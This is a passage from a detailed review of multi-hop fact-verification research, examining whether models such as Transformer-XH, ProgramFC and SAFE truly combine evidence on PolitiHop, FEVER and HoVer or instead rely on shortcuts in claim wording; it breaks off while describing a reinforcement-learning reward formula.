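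Transformer-XH was also more often confident and wrong. It gave its verdict a probability of at least 90% on 115 of the 141 examples, and was correct on 78% of those 115. BERT was that confident on 98 examples and was correct on 86% of them. One possible reason is that BERT reaches high confidence only when the sentences it weights most heavily each lead separately to the same verdict. Transformer-XH passes information between sentences before predicting a verdict from each one, so the verdicts may agree because a mistake has spread from one sentence to the others.

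### More hop layers

Ostrowski and colleagues trained versions of Transformer-XH with one to seven hop layers in the even-split setting.

| Hop layers | Development verdict F1 | Test verdict F1 | Development FEVER score | Test FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 52.5 | 33.0 |
| 2 | 56.1 | 59.8 | 53.9 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 58.1 | 62.9 | 52.5 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 53.3 | 65.0 | 50.4 | 33.0 |
| 5 | 59.6 | 55.3 | 51.8 | 32.0 |
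| 6 | 56.5 | 64.9 | 50.4 | 35.0 |
| 7 | 56.3 | 62.8 | 50.4 | 33.0 |

The PolitiHop researchers found no clear pattern in how the number of layers affected performance, and suggested that the varied annotations might be the reason. Four layers gave the best verdict F1 on the test set and the worst on the development set, while five layers did the reverse. If the number of layers mattered, broadly the same settings should do well on both sets, but the correlation between their verdict F1 scores is about −0.46.

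The FEVER score was highest with two layers on the development set and six on the test set. Ostrowski and colleagues took this as a sign that a fixed number of hops is a weakness, and that a model should learn how many each claim needs. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the highest and lowest test FEVER scores differ by only eight claims, and only the six-layer model scored higher than the one-layer model.

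The attention weights suggest why extra layers had so little effect. In the last hop layer, evidence sentences received about 8% more attention than the average sentence, and other sentences about 3.5% less. In an article of 20 sentences, where the average weight is 0.05, an evidence sentence would get about 0.054 and any other sentence about 0.048. Each sentence therefore took in nearly a plain average of the whole article. The difference is statistically significant (*p* < 10⁻³⁰), but Ostrowski and colleagues acknowledge that its size is "quite limited". Evidence sentences also received slightly less attention from each other (1.076 times the average) than from other sentences (1.085 times). These averages could conceal a few claims in which the model did connect the right sentences.

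### Does this make the task multi-hop?

In their conclusion, Ostrowski and colleagues write that Transformer-XH improves when it has more than one hop layer and when it retrieves more than two evidence sentences. They say this "corroborates the assumption of the multi-hop nature of the task".

The evidence that more layers help is weak. Average verdict F1 on the test set was about three points higher with three to seven layers than with one or two, but individual results varied by much more, and the FEVER scores show no such gain. Even a real improvement would be ambiguous, because one layer already connects every pair of sentences.

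Evidence F1 on the test set rose from 27.6 when the model submitted two sentences to 47.2 with six and 51.0 with ten. But the paper reports an average of 11.75 evidence sentences per test article. Even if that figure counts some sentences more than once, a model that submits two is bound to miss most of them. On the development set, where each example has only one evidence set, evidence F1 stayed between 31.6 and 32.4 with three to seven sentences. The verdict doesn't depend on how many sentences the model submits, so these figures can't show that it combined them.

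*Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), a thesis that includes the PolitiHop paper, attributes the best performance to a multi-hop architecture combined with training on similar data. The results support the benefit of similar training data much better than the benefit of the architecture. Many PolitiHop claims may well need several sentences of evidence, as the annotations suggest, but the experiments do not confirm this or show that Transformer-XH can combine those sentences.

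One result is more favourable to the hop layers. When Ostrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the models on PolitiHop with a marker for each sentence's position in the article, Transformer-XH's test verdict F1 rose from 57.3 to 66.5 and its label accuracy from 80.5 to 84.0. BERT did not improve and ended up ten claims behind Transformer-XH on both label accuracy and the FEVER score. The researchers expected this because BERT processes each sentence separately, but BERT could also have used the positions, for example by giving more weight to a journalist's closing summary.

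On the development set, the position markers raised Transformer-XH's verdict F1 by only 0.6 points and left its FEVER score unchanged. On the test set, they produced seven more correct verdicts, a gain that would be statistically significant only if the versions with and without markers disagreed on nine claims or fewer. Test verdict F1 rose sharply because the rarer verdicts carry so much weight in the score. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds would show whether the gain is real.

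### Later results on PolitiHop

Later papers use two different sets of examples, and readers can usually tell which set a paper used from its percentages. Si, Zhu and Zhou (2023), in *Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification*, report a label accuracy of 71.63% for a RoBERTa-based Transformer-XH with five pieces of evidence per claim. That is 101 of the 141 development examples, compared with 98 for always answering "false".

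Si and colleagues used this model to test methods for finding the smallest part of the input that leaves a verdict unchanged. Three of the methods they compared with their own had exactly 69.50% accuracy and a verdict F1 of 27.34, the same scores as answering "false" every time. Their own method had the same accuracy but a slightly higher F1, so it must have given other verdicts at least occasionally.

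Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fact in Fragments*, used GPT-3.5 to split each claim into smaller facts and check them one by one. They report accuracy of 74.14% and a verdict F1 of 57.69, compared with 72.34% and 55.80 for the best earlier method. The earlier method's figures are identical to those Si and colleagues reported on the development set. If both systems were tested on the same 141 examples, the new one got only two or three more right, far too few to support the 0.01 significance level that Zheng and colleagues give for their improvements. Their accuracy also doesn't match a whole number of correct answers out of 141 or 200, so it may be an average over several runs.

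*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on predicting PolitiFact's verdicts, though not on PolitiHop. In one setup, the models received only the claim and its speaker, though some could also search the web. In another, they also received summaries of relevant articles. Reasoning and web search were not enough for reliable verdicts without these curated summaries. PolitiHop systems always have a similar advantage, because they start with the fact-checker's own article.

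*Causal Walk* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) compares several models on PolitiHop's 200 test claims. It also introduces a harder version that replaces the non-evidence sentences with misleading evidence GPT-4 wrote about a similar claim.

| Model | Label accuracy, PolitiHop | Label accuracy, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Concat (joined sentences) | 76.0 | 71.5 |
| GEAR | 75.5 | 73.5 |
| KGAT | 77.0 | 74.0 |
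| Transformer-XH | 75.5 | 72.3 |
| Causal Walk | 80.0 | 79.0 |

On the original claims, the numbers of correct verdicts from the first four models differed by at most three, and none of these models got more than four more claims right than a program that always answers "false". Joining the sentences into one text worked as well as exchanging information through a graph. Causal Walk, the team's own system, follows paths from one sentence to the next, reaches a verdict for each path and averages the results. It also corrects for misleading patterns in the data. Its accuracy fell to 77.0% without this correction, and to 78.0% when it was trained to follow the annotators' evidence.

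One such regularity is a stock sentence beginning "The post was flagged as part", which appears 85 times in PolitiHop's training data, mostly with false claims. To make such cues less predictive, Zhang and colleagues dropped the half-true claims and had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each remaining claim, with evidence that leads to the opposite verdict. Exactly half the claims in the resulting symmetric dataset are false.

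| Model | Original claims | Symmetric dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Always "refuted" | 87.7 | 50.0 |
| GEAR | 89.5 | 51.2 |
| Causal Walk | 88.3 | 57.0 |

GEAR's accuracy fell by 38 points, mostly because the mix of verdicts changed. It was less than two points more accurate than always giving the same verdict on the original claims, and about one point more accurate on the symmetric ones. Causal Walk's seven-point margin on the symmetric dataset is larger than sampling error would readily explain, though the model still gave the wrong verdict on 43% of the claims.

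## Correct verdicts without combining evidence

A correct verdict on a claim that annotators marked with several evidence sentences does not show that the model combined them. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Causal Walk, nevertheless write that their results on FEVER claims with more than two pieces of evidence prove that "the graph-based model has strong multi-hop reasoning ability".

This follows only if the claims needed all the marked sentences, the models relied on the evidence rather than on the claim's wording, and they combined the sentences instead of picking one. A claim can have many marked sentences without needing them all, as with the long list of evidence for "Akshay Kumar is an actor".

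| Model | Accuracy on FEVER | Accuracy on claims with more than two pieces of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Concat (joined sentences) | 82.1 | 86.3 |
| GEAR | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| KGAT | 86.7 | 89.9 |
| Transformer-XH | 83.1 | 86.6 |

All four models, including BERT-Concat, which has no graph, were more accurate on the claims with more evidence. The graph models' lead over BERT-Concat was also smaller on those claims, falling from 4.6 points to 3.6 for KGAT and from 4.4 to 0.7 for GEAR. If the graphs helped mainly by combining sentences, one would expect the lead to grow.

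### Guessing from the claim alone

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT to judge FEVER's claims without evidence. The model gave the correct verdict for 61.7% of the development claims, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same verdict. UNC-NLP's verdict model, which used evidence, was only about eight points better.

The wording of claims seems to be the main reason models can reach correct verdicts on FEVER without combining evidence. FEVER's annotators made many false claims by negating true ones, often with the same phrases. In the training set, 83% of claims containing "did not" are labeled REFUTED, as are 88% of those with "failed to" and 90% of those with "yet to". In the development set, the shares are 90%, 96% and 96%, so a model that learns these cues in training also benefits from them in testing.

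To find such phrases, the researchers ranked each phrase *w* by its local mutual information with a label *l*:

$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)} .$$

The logarithm is large when the label is much more common with the phrase than in general. Multiplying by *p(w, l)*, the frequency of the phrase and the label together, keeps rare phrases from ranking highest.

A model can also guess a verdict from world knowledge. To estimate how much this matters, Schuster and colleagues trained an older network on the claims alone, once with word vectors learned from other text and once with random ones. Its accuracy was 57.3% with the learned vectors and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of its lead over chance came from the claims' wording. BERT, whose pretraining text included Wikipedia, may have relied more on world knowledge.

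*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports a similar result for RoBERTa. When the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims were left out, the model got 79.1% right from the claim alone and 92.2% with evidence. On LIAR-PLUS, RoBERTa did better when given only the claim than when also given the accompanying text. The PolitiHop models trained on LIAR-PLUS may therefore have learned to predict verdicts partly from how politicians phrase their claims.

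Jiang and colleagues knew about FEVER's negation cues and tried to keep them out of HoVer. They included negated two-document claims, 60% of which contain no explicit negation word. They also used BERT to choose the new words for some altered claims, because people tended to reuse a small vocabulary. The table shows how well a model did on the development set with and without the gold evidence.

| Documents needed | Always the commoner label | Claim only | With gold evidence | Gain from evidence |
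|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.7 | 57.5 | 79.8 | 22.3 |
| 3 | 52.8 | 67.7 | 83.5 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 50.8 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 15.0 |
| All | 50.0 | 63.7 | 81.2 | 17.5 |

The precautions seem to have worked fairly well for two-document claims, where the claim-only model was barely more accurate than always guessing the more common label. The model did much better on longer claims, and adding evidence improved accuracy less there, even though these claims should depend most on combining documents.

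The two models were right on 63.7% and 81.2% of all claims, so both must have been right on at least 44.9% of them. For those claims, a correct verdict doesn't indicate that the model used the evidence.

### Judging one piece of evidence at a time

A model that does use the evidence may need only part of it. Two teams tested this on HotpotQA with models that could not combine information from different texts. Jiang and colleagues rewrote HotpotQA's questions to make HoVer's first claims.

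In one version of HotpotQA, each question comes with ten paragraphs, two with gold evidence and eight distractors. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) gave BERT the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, BERT produced an answer and estimated how likely the paragraph was to contain one. The system then used the answer from the paragraph with the highest estimate. Its F1 was 67.1, while the best system they compared it with scored 69.8.

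One question is about the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. One paragraph identifies the animal as the bonobo, and another gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer without knowing what the reserve protects.

People can take this shortcut too. On 200 bridge questions, they scored an F1 of 87.4 with all ten paragraphs, and another group missing one of the two gold paragraphs still scored 82.1. Min and colleagues examined 100 such questions and judged that only 27 required several hops. Another 35 had distractors that were too easy to rule out, as in the bonobo example, and 26 included details a reader could ignore.

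Harder distractors, chosen from paragraphs the model rated highly, lowered its F1 to 46.8, but retraining on similar distractors raised it to 60.1. The model did little better than chance on comparison questions, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. Checking the claim that Grant worked with Washington requires a similar comparison of dates.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested models that scored each sentence separately and had to pick one that contained the answer. The better model succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA's questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice.

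One of these questions asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended route goes from the family to the Oberoi Group, then to Delhi. But the sentence that places the company's head office in Delhi shares so many words with the question that a model can pick it directly. If someone rewrote the question as a claim that the family is part of a hotel company based in Delhi, a model could answer SUPPORTED from that sentence without checking that the family is connected to the company.

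Verdicts may be even easier to guess than answers, because there are only two or three to choose from. Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. A model given only the question and the options chose correctly 68.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for a model that also had the text. The wrong options were random names from the documents, so more carefully chosen ones would probably make guessing harder.

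### Complete evidence that the verdict ignores

The FEVER score doesn't rule out these shortcuts, because it checks the evidence and the verdict separately. Suppose a system combines Subramanian and Lee's retriever, which found complete evidence for 90.5% of the claims that need it, with the BERT model that judges claims without evidence. If success at one task is unrelated to success at the other, the system's FEVER score on the development set would be at least

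$$0.905 \times 0.617 \approx 0.56 .$$

The true figure would be somewhat higher, because NOT ENOUGH INFO claims need no evidence. FEVER's original system, which did base its verdicts on evidence, scored much lower on the test set.

Models can also reach correct verdicts when retrieval fails. One version of HoVer's original pipeline judged 73.7% of the development claims correctly, but it both reached the correct verdict and found evidence from every required document for only 14.5% of all development claims. About four in five of its correct verdicts therefore lacked complete evidence. HoVer's merged label makes this easier, because a program that answers NOT-SUPPORTED whenever evidence is missing will be right about half the time.

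The system of Pavlíček and colleagues also made the opposite error, reporting a lack of evidence in 33 cases where it had complete evidence. The language model abstained in 15 of these. In the other 18, automatic checks overturned its definite verdict, as happened with the Labor Day claim. The requirement for a supporting passage could also cause this error on claims like the one about the Rodney King riots, where neither sentence supports the claim by itself. If a model correctly combined the two sentences and marked each as inconclusive, its verdict would be changed to NOT ENOUGH INFO.

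### Removing a required sentence

A more direct test is to remove a sentence needed to judge the claim and see whether the verdict changes to NOT ENOUGH INFO. FEVER includes the false claim that *The Endless River* is an album by a band formed in 1967. One evidence sentence attributes the album to Pink Floyd, and the other gives the band's founding year as 1965. Neither is enough to refute the claim alone, because the first doesn't give the founding year and the second doesn't connect the band to the album. A model that still answers REFUTED after one is removed must be relying on something else, such as the claim's wording or what it learned about Pink Floyd in pretraining.

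Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, ran this test with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They used only claims that all three models had judged correctly with the full evidence. After removing a sentence, they sorted the cases by whether the models considered the rest sufficient, and asked people the same question. (For HoVer, a model counted as finding the evidence insufficient if it answered NOT-SUPPORTED.)

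| Models' view of the remaining evidence | FEVER: people found it insufficient | HoVer: people found it insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| All three considered it sufficient | 119 of 200 | 156 of 200 |
| The models disagreed | 137 of 200 | 192 of 200 |
| All three considered it insufficient | 178 of 200 | 195 of 200 |

When all three models kept their verdict on a HoVer claim after information was removed from the evidence, they were usually wrong to keep it. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases for each group, so the table doesn't show how often models fail overall. The models did better when the missing information was a phrase within a sentence. People then disagreed in only 55 of the 200 HoVer cases where all three models treated the evidence as sufficient.

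The human judgements also help show whether claims need all their annotated evidence. Across the three groups, people considered the missing sentence necessary in 543 of 600 HoVer cases and 434 of 600 FEVER cases. These are not random samples, but they suggest that HoVer's evidence contains few unnecessary sentences.

HoVer turned out to have shortcuts, though. Without any evidence, BERT predicted SUPPORTED for 36% of the HoVer cases in this collection, RoBERTa for 23% and ALBERT for 14%. On the FEVER cases, the models gave a definite verdict without evidence less than 4% of the time.

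### Altering one link

Another test is to change a fact in the evidence. If the Pink Floyd sentence gave 1967 as the founding year, the verdict on the claim about *The Endless River* should change from REFUTED to SUPPORTED. A model that answers from the claim alone, or from memory, will give the same verdict as before.

Schuster and colleagues built a test of this kind from 239 FEVER claims and their evidence. For each claim, they wrote a new claim and new evidence that contradict the originals but have the same verdict. For example, the original claim and evidence describe Tim Roth as an English actor, and the new ones describe him as American. Each claim is supported by its own evidence and refuted by the other evidence. When every claim is paired with both pieces of evidence, it appears equally often with each verdict, so a model that ignores the evidence can get only half of the pairs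 right. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER claims to 58.3% on the new pairs, and UNC-NLP's model fell from 81.8% to 58.7%.

If altering one evidence sentence changes the verdict, the model used that sentence but did not necessarily combine it with another. A stricter test would try every combination of the original and altered versions of both sentences. For the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the country's most populous county, invented evidence could place the riots in Cook County, name Cook County as the most populous, or do both.

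| Evidence places the riots in | Evidence gives the most populous county as | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County | Los Angeles County | SUPPORTED |
| Cook County | Los Angeles County | REFUTED |
| Los Angeles County | Cook County | REFUTED |
| Cook County | Cook County | SUPPORTED |

Suppose a model scores each sentence separately, adds the two scores, and answers SUPPORTED if the total is positive and REFUTED if it is negative. Let *a* be the score of the sentence about the riots and *b* the score of the sentence about population, with *L* for Los Angeles and *C* for Cook. To get all four verdicts right, the model would need

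$$a_L+b_L>0, \qquad a_C+b_L<0, \qquad a_L+b_C<0, \qquad a_C+b_C>0 .$$

The two positive totals add up to *a_L* + *a_C* + *b_L* + *b_C*, and so do the two negative ones, so this sum would have to be both greater and less than zero. That is impossible, so this model must get at least one verdict wrong. To get all four right, a model has to relate the county in one sentence to the county in the other.

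### Composite claims

Researchers can also change the claim so that a partial check gives the wrong answer. In *DeSePtion*, Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020) wrote 1,000 claims to defeat FEVER systems, and 417 of the claims combined several statements. One is that Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author. Her Wikipedia page says she was an author but doesn't mention New York. The right verdict is therefore NOT ENOUGH INFO, but a model that checks only whether she was an author will answer SUPPORTED.

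Other claims need evidence from a second page. The researchers took the claim that *The Nice Guys* is a 2016 action comedy film and added that its director was a Danish screenwriter known for *Lethal Weapon*. To check the new claim, a program has to find out that Shane Black directed the film and then check Black's page.

The systems in the 2019 FEVER competition had average FEVER scores of only 12% on true claims that needed such an extra page and 7% on false ones. These scores don't show whether the systems failed to find the evidence or to combine it, but the results of Hidey and colleagues' two systems separate these problems better.

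| Type of claim | System | Complete evidence found | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two statements joined by a word such as "and" | Baseline | 92.0% | 17.0% |
| Two statements joined by a word such as "and" | Improved | 92.0% | 40.7% |
| Extra page needed | Baseline | 29.1% | 55.8% |
| Extra page needed | Improved | 45.4% | 33.7% |

On claims that joined statements, the baseline nearly always found the evidence but rarely gave the right verdict. On claims that needed evidence from an extra page, the improved system found complete evidence more often than the baseline but gave fewer correct verdicts. Hidey and colleagues suggest that the baseline may have learned biases in the claims or the mix of labels instead of how claims relate to evidence. If so, some of its verdicts were probably correct only by chance.

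### Training models to avoid shortcuts

The simplest remedy is to give more weight in training to claims that break the usual pattern, such as true ones containing "did not". Schuster and colleagues chose the weights so that such phrases no longer predicted the verdict. BERT's accuracy on their new pairs rose from 58.3% to 61.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. Some loss is expected, since the same cues help a model classify ordinary claims.

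*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) instead trains a claim-only model to help correct the main model. One of its two methods multiplies the two models' probabilities during training, as in Hinton's products of experts. When the claim-only model predicts the right verdict, the main model gains little from learning the same cues in the claim. The two methods improved BERT's accuracy on Schuster and colleagues' test by 9.8 and 7.5 points.

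These methods target cues in the claim, so they don't stop a model from relying on one sentence of evidence. To address this, Atanasova and colleagues also trained models on incomplete evidence. They removed parts of the gold evidence and, when two other models both classified the remainder as insufficient, added it to the training data with the label NOT ENOUGH INFO (NOT-SUPPORTED for HoVer). They also added a distracting sentence to the full gold evidence and kept the original verdict, so that models would learn to ignore irrelevant text.

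With this training, BERT's F1 at recognising missing evidence rose from 58.2 to 75.0 on HoVer and from 59.5 to 67.2 on FEVER. Its ordinary verdicts also improved slightly. Some errors remained. One HoVer claim is that two named physicists and a man knighted in 1920 developed the Bragg–Gray cavity theory. Given only a sentence about William Henry Bragg's knighthood, RoBERTa still predicted SUPPORTED, although the sentence did not connect him with the theory.

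Hidey and colleagues had their improved system predict a verdict after each new sentence of evidence. For the claim that Michelle Obama's husband was born in Kenya, a sentence saying that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii should give NOT ENOUGH INFO, because it doesn't say whom he married. The verdict should change to REFUTED only when the system adds evidence that he married Michelle Obama. Predicting verdicts this way avoids the problem with BERT-Pair's training on partial evidence.

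Causal Walk's correction for misleading patterns uses a method from causal inference called front-door adjustment. With *G* for the graph of the claim and its evidence, *r* for a path through it and *L* for the verdict, the formula is

$$P(L\mid do(G)) = \sum_r P(r\mid G)\sum_g P(L\mid r,g)\,P(g) .$$

The notation *do(G)* means the effect of the input itself, excluding hidden factors that influence both the input and the verdict. For each path, the formula averages the verdict over graphs *g* from the training data, which should reduce the influence of an association between one kind of article and one verdict. The model approximates this average with a small set of typical graphs for each verdict.

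The method assumes that the evidence affects the verdict only through the path, and that the hidden influences don't affect the path directly. The second assumption is doubtful, because the network learns which paths to follow from the same biased data. A path could easily run through PolitiHop's stock sentence about flagged posts. In the hardest test, where each claim and its counterpart had the same evidence, Causal Walk was right 54.1% of the time, which is within sampling error of the 50% expected from guessing.

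### Language models that already know the answer

Correct verdicts from large language models are even harder to interpret, because these models can often judge a claim from memory. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) tested this on nine datasets, using a measure that reaches 100 when a model separates true from false claims perfectly. GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 without evidence, while the much smaller Phi-4-mini averaged 76.5 with retrieved evidence.

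A model can legitimately rely on memory for the fact that Pink Floyd formed in 1965, but memory can go out of date. Schuster and colleagues point out that the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon was true until she won it in July 2019. Altered evidence is therefore a particularly useful test for these models, because the right verdict can contradict what is stored in memory.

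Training can also damage a language model's ability to recognise insufficient evidence. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on scientific claims, including 54 cases in which people had confirmed that the evidence was related to the claim but insufficient. Before fine-tuning, the model recognised 96.3% of these cases, partly because it chose NOT ENOUGH INFO too often. After fine-tuning on examples in which a fixed placeholder stood in for missing evidence, it recognised only 1.1%. When the training examples instead mixed placeholders, unrelated text and related but insufficient text, it recognised 85.6%.

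The same problem appeared on HoVer. A model trained with placeholders had a perfect F1 for NOT ENOUGH INFO when the test examples also used placeholders, but an F1 of zero when they were missing one required fact instead. This is a particular risk with FEVER because its NOT ENOUGH INFO claims have no gold evidence, so researchers must choose what text to pair with them.

*REALHOP* (2026) applied removal tests to multi-hop questions and found that neither annotated hops nor carefully chosen distractors ensure that a model needs the intended evidence. It proposed building questions that require every step, then testing whether models can still answer them when some evidence is missing.

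Such tests can create new shortcuts. *ChainCheck* (2026) examines whether models learn to recognise the edit instead of judging whether the evidence is sufficient, and warns that near-perfect scores can hide this. For instance, if incomplete evidence is always shorter than complete evidence, a model could pass a removal test just by measuring the evidence's length.

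## Splitting a claim into steps with large language models

Since about 2023, many systems have used a large language model to split a claim into smaller questions. They answer each question from retrieved text and combine the answers into a verdict. A person can read the intermediate answers and see where the reasoning went wrong. Earlier graph models such as Transformer-XH leave no readable record of how they reached a verdict, so researchers have to remove or alter evidence to find out what the verdict depended on.

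The parts have to stay connected, though. Take the false claim that *The Endless River* is an album by a band formed in 1967. A careless split gives two statements, that a band made the album and that a band formed in 1967. Both are true, since plenty of bands formed that year, but the claim is still false. If *A(x)* means that band *x* made the album and *F(x)* that band *x* formed in 1967, then

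$$\exists x\,\big(A(x)\wedge F(x)\big) \quad\text{says more than}\quad \exists x\,A(x)\;\wedge\;\exists x\,F(x).$$

To check the claim, a system has to carry the name it finds in one step into the next.

### A four-document claim as a program

*Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes ProgramFC, a system that splits a claim into steps with variables, as in a computer program. It gives the claim to Codex, a language model trained on code, along with 20 examples of claims that people have turned into short programs. Codex writes a program using three functions. Question returns an answer, Verify judges a simple statement true or false, and Predict combines the results with "and", "or" and "not". Another language model, FLAN-T5, carries out the Question and Verify steps.

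One of the 20 examples is the version of HoVer's Ford Fusion claim that names neither the car nor Patrick Carpentier. The claim is that the model of car Trevor Bayne drives came out for the 2006 model year, and that the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season drives it in NASCAR. The table simplifies the program's wording and assumes that every step succeeds.

| Step | Function | Input | Result | Pages needed |
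|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question | Which car does Trevor Bayne drive? | Ford Fusion | Bayne |
| 2 | Verify | The Ford Fusion came out for the 2006 model year | True | Ford Fusion |
| 3 | Question | Who was the 1997 CART Rookie of the Year? | Patrick Carpentier | 1997 season |
| 4 | Verify | Patrick Carpentier drives the same model as Trevor Bayne in NASCAR | True | Carpentier, Bayne |
| 5 | Predict | Step 2 and step 4 | Supported | None |

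The program shows which steps depend on others. Step 2 needs the car from step 1, and step 4 needs the driver from step 3, but steps 1 and 3 could run in either order. In Transformer-XH, any order in the reasoning is implicit in the vectors passed between sentences. The program also helps with retrieval, because by step 4 the system can search for Carpentier by name.

Even this handwritten example has a flaw. Step 4 describes the car again instead of using the answer from step 1, so FLAN-T5 has to identify Bayne's car twice.

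Codex writes the whole program before the system has read any evidence. This suits HoVer, where the wording of a claim usually reveals the steps. It works less well when the steps are implicit, as in Pan and colleagues' example that Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop. Checking that means comparing two dates the claim doesn't mention, and Codex did poorly on claims of this kind. The FEVER claim that Grant worked with Washington would presumably be hard for the same reason.

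### What the programs gained

Pan and colleagues tested ProgramFC on HoVer. The scores below are macro-F1, the same measure as verdict F1 on PolitiHop. Random guessing would score about 50. "Direct" means a model read the claim with all the evidence and gave a verdict in one step. ProgramFC's verdict is the majority vote of five programs.

| Evidence | Documents needed | FLAN-T5, direct | Codex, direct | ProgramFC |
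|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 2 | 73.7 | 70.6 | 75.7 |
| Gold | 3 | 65.7 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| Gold | 4 | 58.1 | 63.5 | 66.8 |
| Retrieved | 2 | 69.0 | 65.1 | 70.3 |
| Retrieved | 3 | 60.2 | 56.6 | 63.4 |
| Retrieved | 4 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 57.7 |

With gold evidence, ProgramFC's lead over FLAN-T5 grew from 2.0 points on two-document claims to 8.7 on four-document claims. Pan and colleagues concluded that the programs become more effective as the reasoning gets deeper. But ProgramFC also relies on Codex, which did better than FLAN-T5 on four-document claims. ProgramFC's lead over Codex did not grow with the number of documents. It was 5.0 points on two-document claims, 2.0 on three-document claims and 3.3 on four-document claims.

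The programs may therefore have helped a weak model mainly by doing work that a stronger one could do without them. Results for other sizes of FLAN-T5 fit this explanation. On four-document claims, the 80-million-parameter version with programs did about as well as the 11-billion-parameter version without them.

Longer claims also led to worse programs. Pan and colleagues examined 100 wrong verdicts for each number of documents and found that the program was faulty in 29 of the two-document cases and 77 of the four-document ones. For example, one four-document claim says that Emery, a ghost town, is near the city close to the Ohio Turnpike. Codex's program looked up a city near Emery and then checked whether that city was near the one by the turnpike.

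### Reviewing each step

*ReflectFact*, from August 2026, tries to catch such mistakes before they affect the verdict. It uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and identifies unnamed entities before splitting the claim. For the Ford Fusion claim, it would identify the 1997 Rookie of the Year as Carpentier and replace the description with his name. It then splits the rewritten claim into questions, answers each from the evidence, and uses the answers to reach a verdict.

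Replacing a description with a title can remove the detail that makes a claim false. One claim mentions a 2017 American black comedy crime film, but the film that fits the rest of the description, *War Dogs*, came out in a different year. If a model replaces the description with the title, the claim no longer contains the wrong year.

ReflectFact has the model review its own result after each reasoning step, with a reminder that the step is part of a fact-check. If the model finds an inconsistency, it redoes the step. Without this review, macro-F1 on HoVer fell by 2.7 points for claims that need evidence from two documents, 3.1 for three and 3.8 for four. In a sample of 40 errors that remained even with the review, 33 arose while the system was splitting the claim and answering the questions, and 24 of those were facts the model had made up.

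Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, had less success with self-review. They gave five small language models multi-hop questions rather than claims, with ten passages per question, some of them irrelevant. When the models checked their own steps, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. One question required the 1900 population of Arizona's second-largest city, Tucson. The model's self-check directed it to look for Phoenix's population instead, and then to look elsewhere when the passages didn't give that figure.

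SAFE uses a separate verifier model to check each step against the passages before the next step begins. Each step must state one relation between two things. If the passages don't support a step, the verifier returns an explanation of the problem and a suggested correction. This raised average accuracy to 85.6%, though part of the gain may come from the verifier's training on questions from the same three benchmarks. The gain was smaller for stronger models (3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.3 for GPT-5.4 mini), and with only 300 questions, differences of that size could be due to chance.

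The results on self-review don't necessarily conflict. ReflectFact used only gold evidence, so the model had fewer irrelevant facts to pick up by mistake during review. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, self-review raised the share of answers that exactly matched the annotated wording from 48.9% to 52.4%, even though overall accuracy fell.

### Correct answers from invalid steps

Kwon and colleagues also found evidence that a correct answer does not guarantee valid reasoning. In one experiment, they removed a gold passage from each question's evidence. Three models still answered 44.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 85.8% when the verifier wrote a search query to find what was missing. The remaining passages may have supported some of the 44.9%, but many of those answers probably came from memory or guesswork.

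Some benchmark questions can't be answered from their gold passages alone. One asks which film won Lauren Bacall's husband his only Oscar. The gold passages say that Humphrey Bogart won for *The African Queen* and that he and Bacall starred in a radio series, but not that they were married. A model can reach the annotated answer only by assuming the marriage or already knowing about it. Kwon and colleagues' automatic check found no complete path from the gold passages to the answer for 3% to 14% of questions, depending on the dataset, though some of these were false alarms.

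Of the errors that the SAFE verifier caught, 59% occurred in the first three steps. Later steps build on earlier ones, so this is a reason to check during the reasoning instead of afterwards.

### Training a model to write better chains

Simply asking a model for a structured chain of reasoning can make it less accurate. *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (May 2026) describes a format in which a model lists facts from the evidence, then intermediate conclusions, then the verdict. Each conclusion may depend only on items already listed. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used this format without special training, its average accuracy on HoVer and EX-FEVER fell from 58.4% to 54.0%.

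The researchers had a larger model write 10,539 example chains and trained Qwen3-8B on almost all of them. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several chains for the same claim and learns to favour the ones with above-average rewards. The reward *R* for a chain is

$$R = R_c + \beta_s\,\gamma\tanh\!\left(\frac{|U|-|V|}{\delta}\right) + \beta_l R_l .$$

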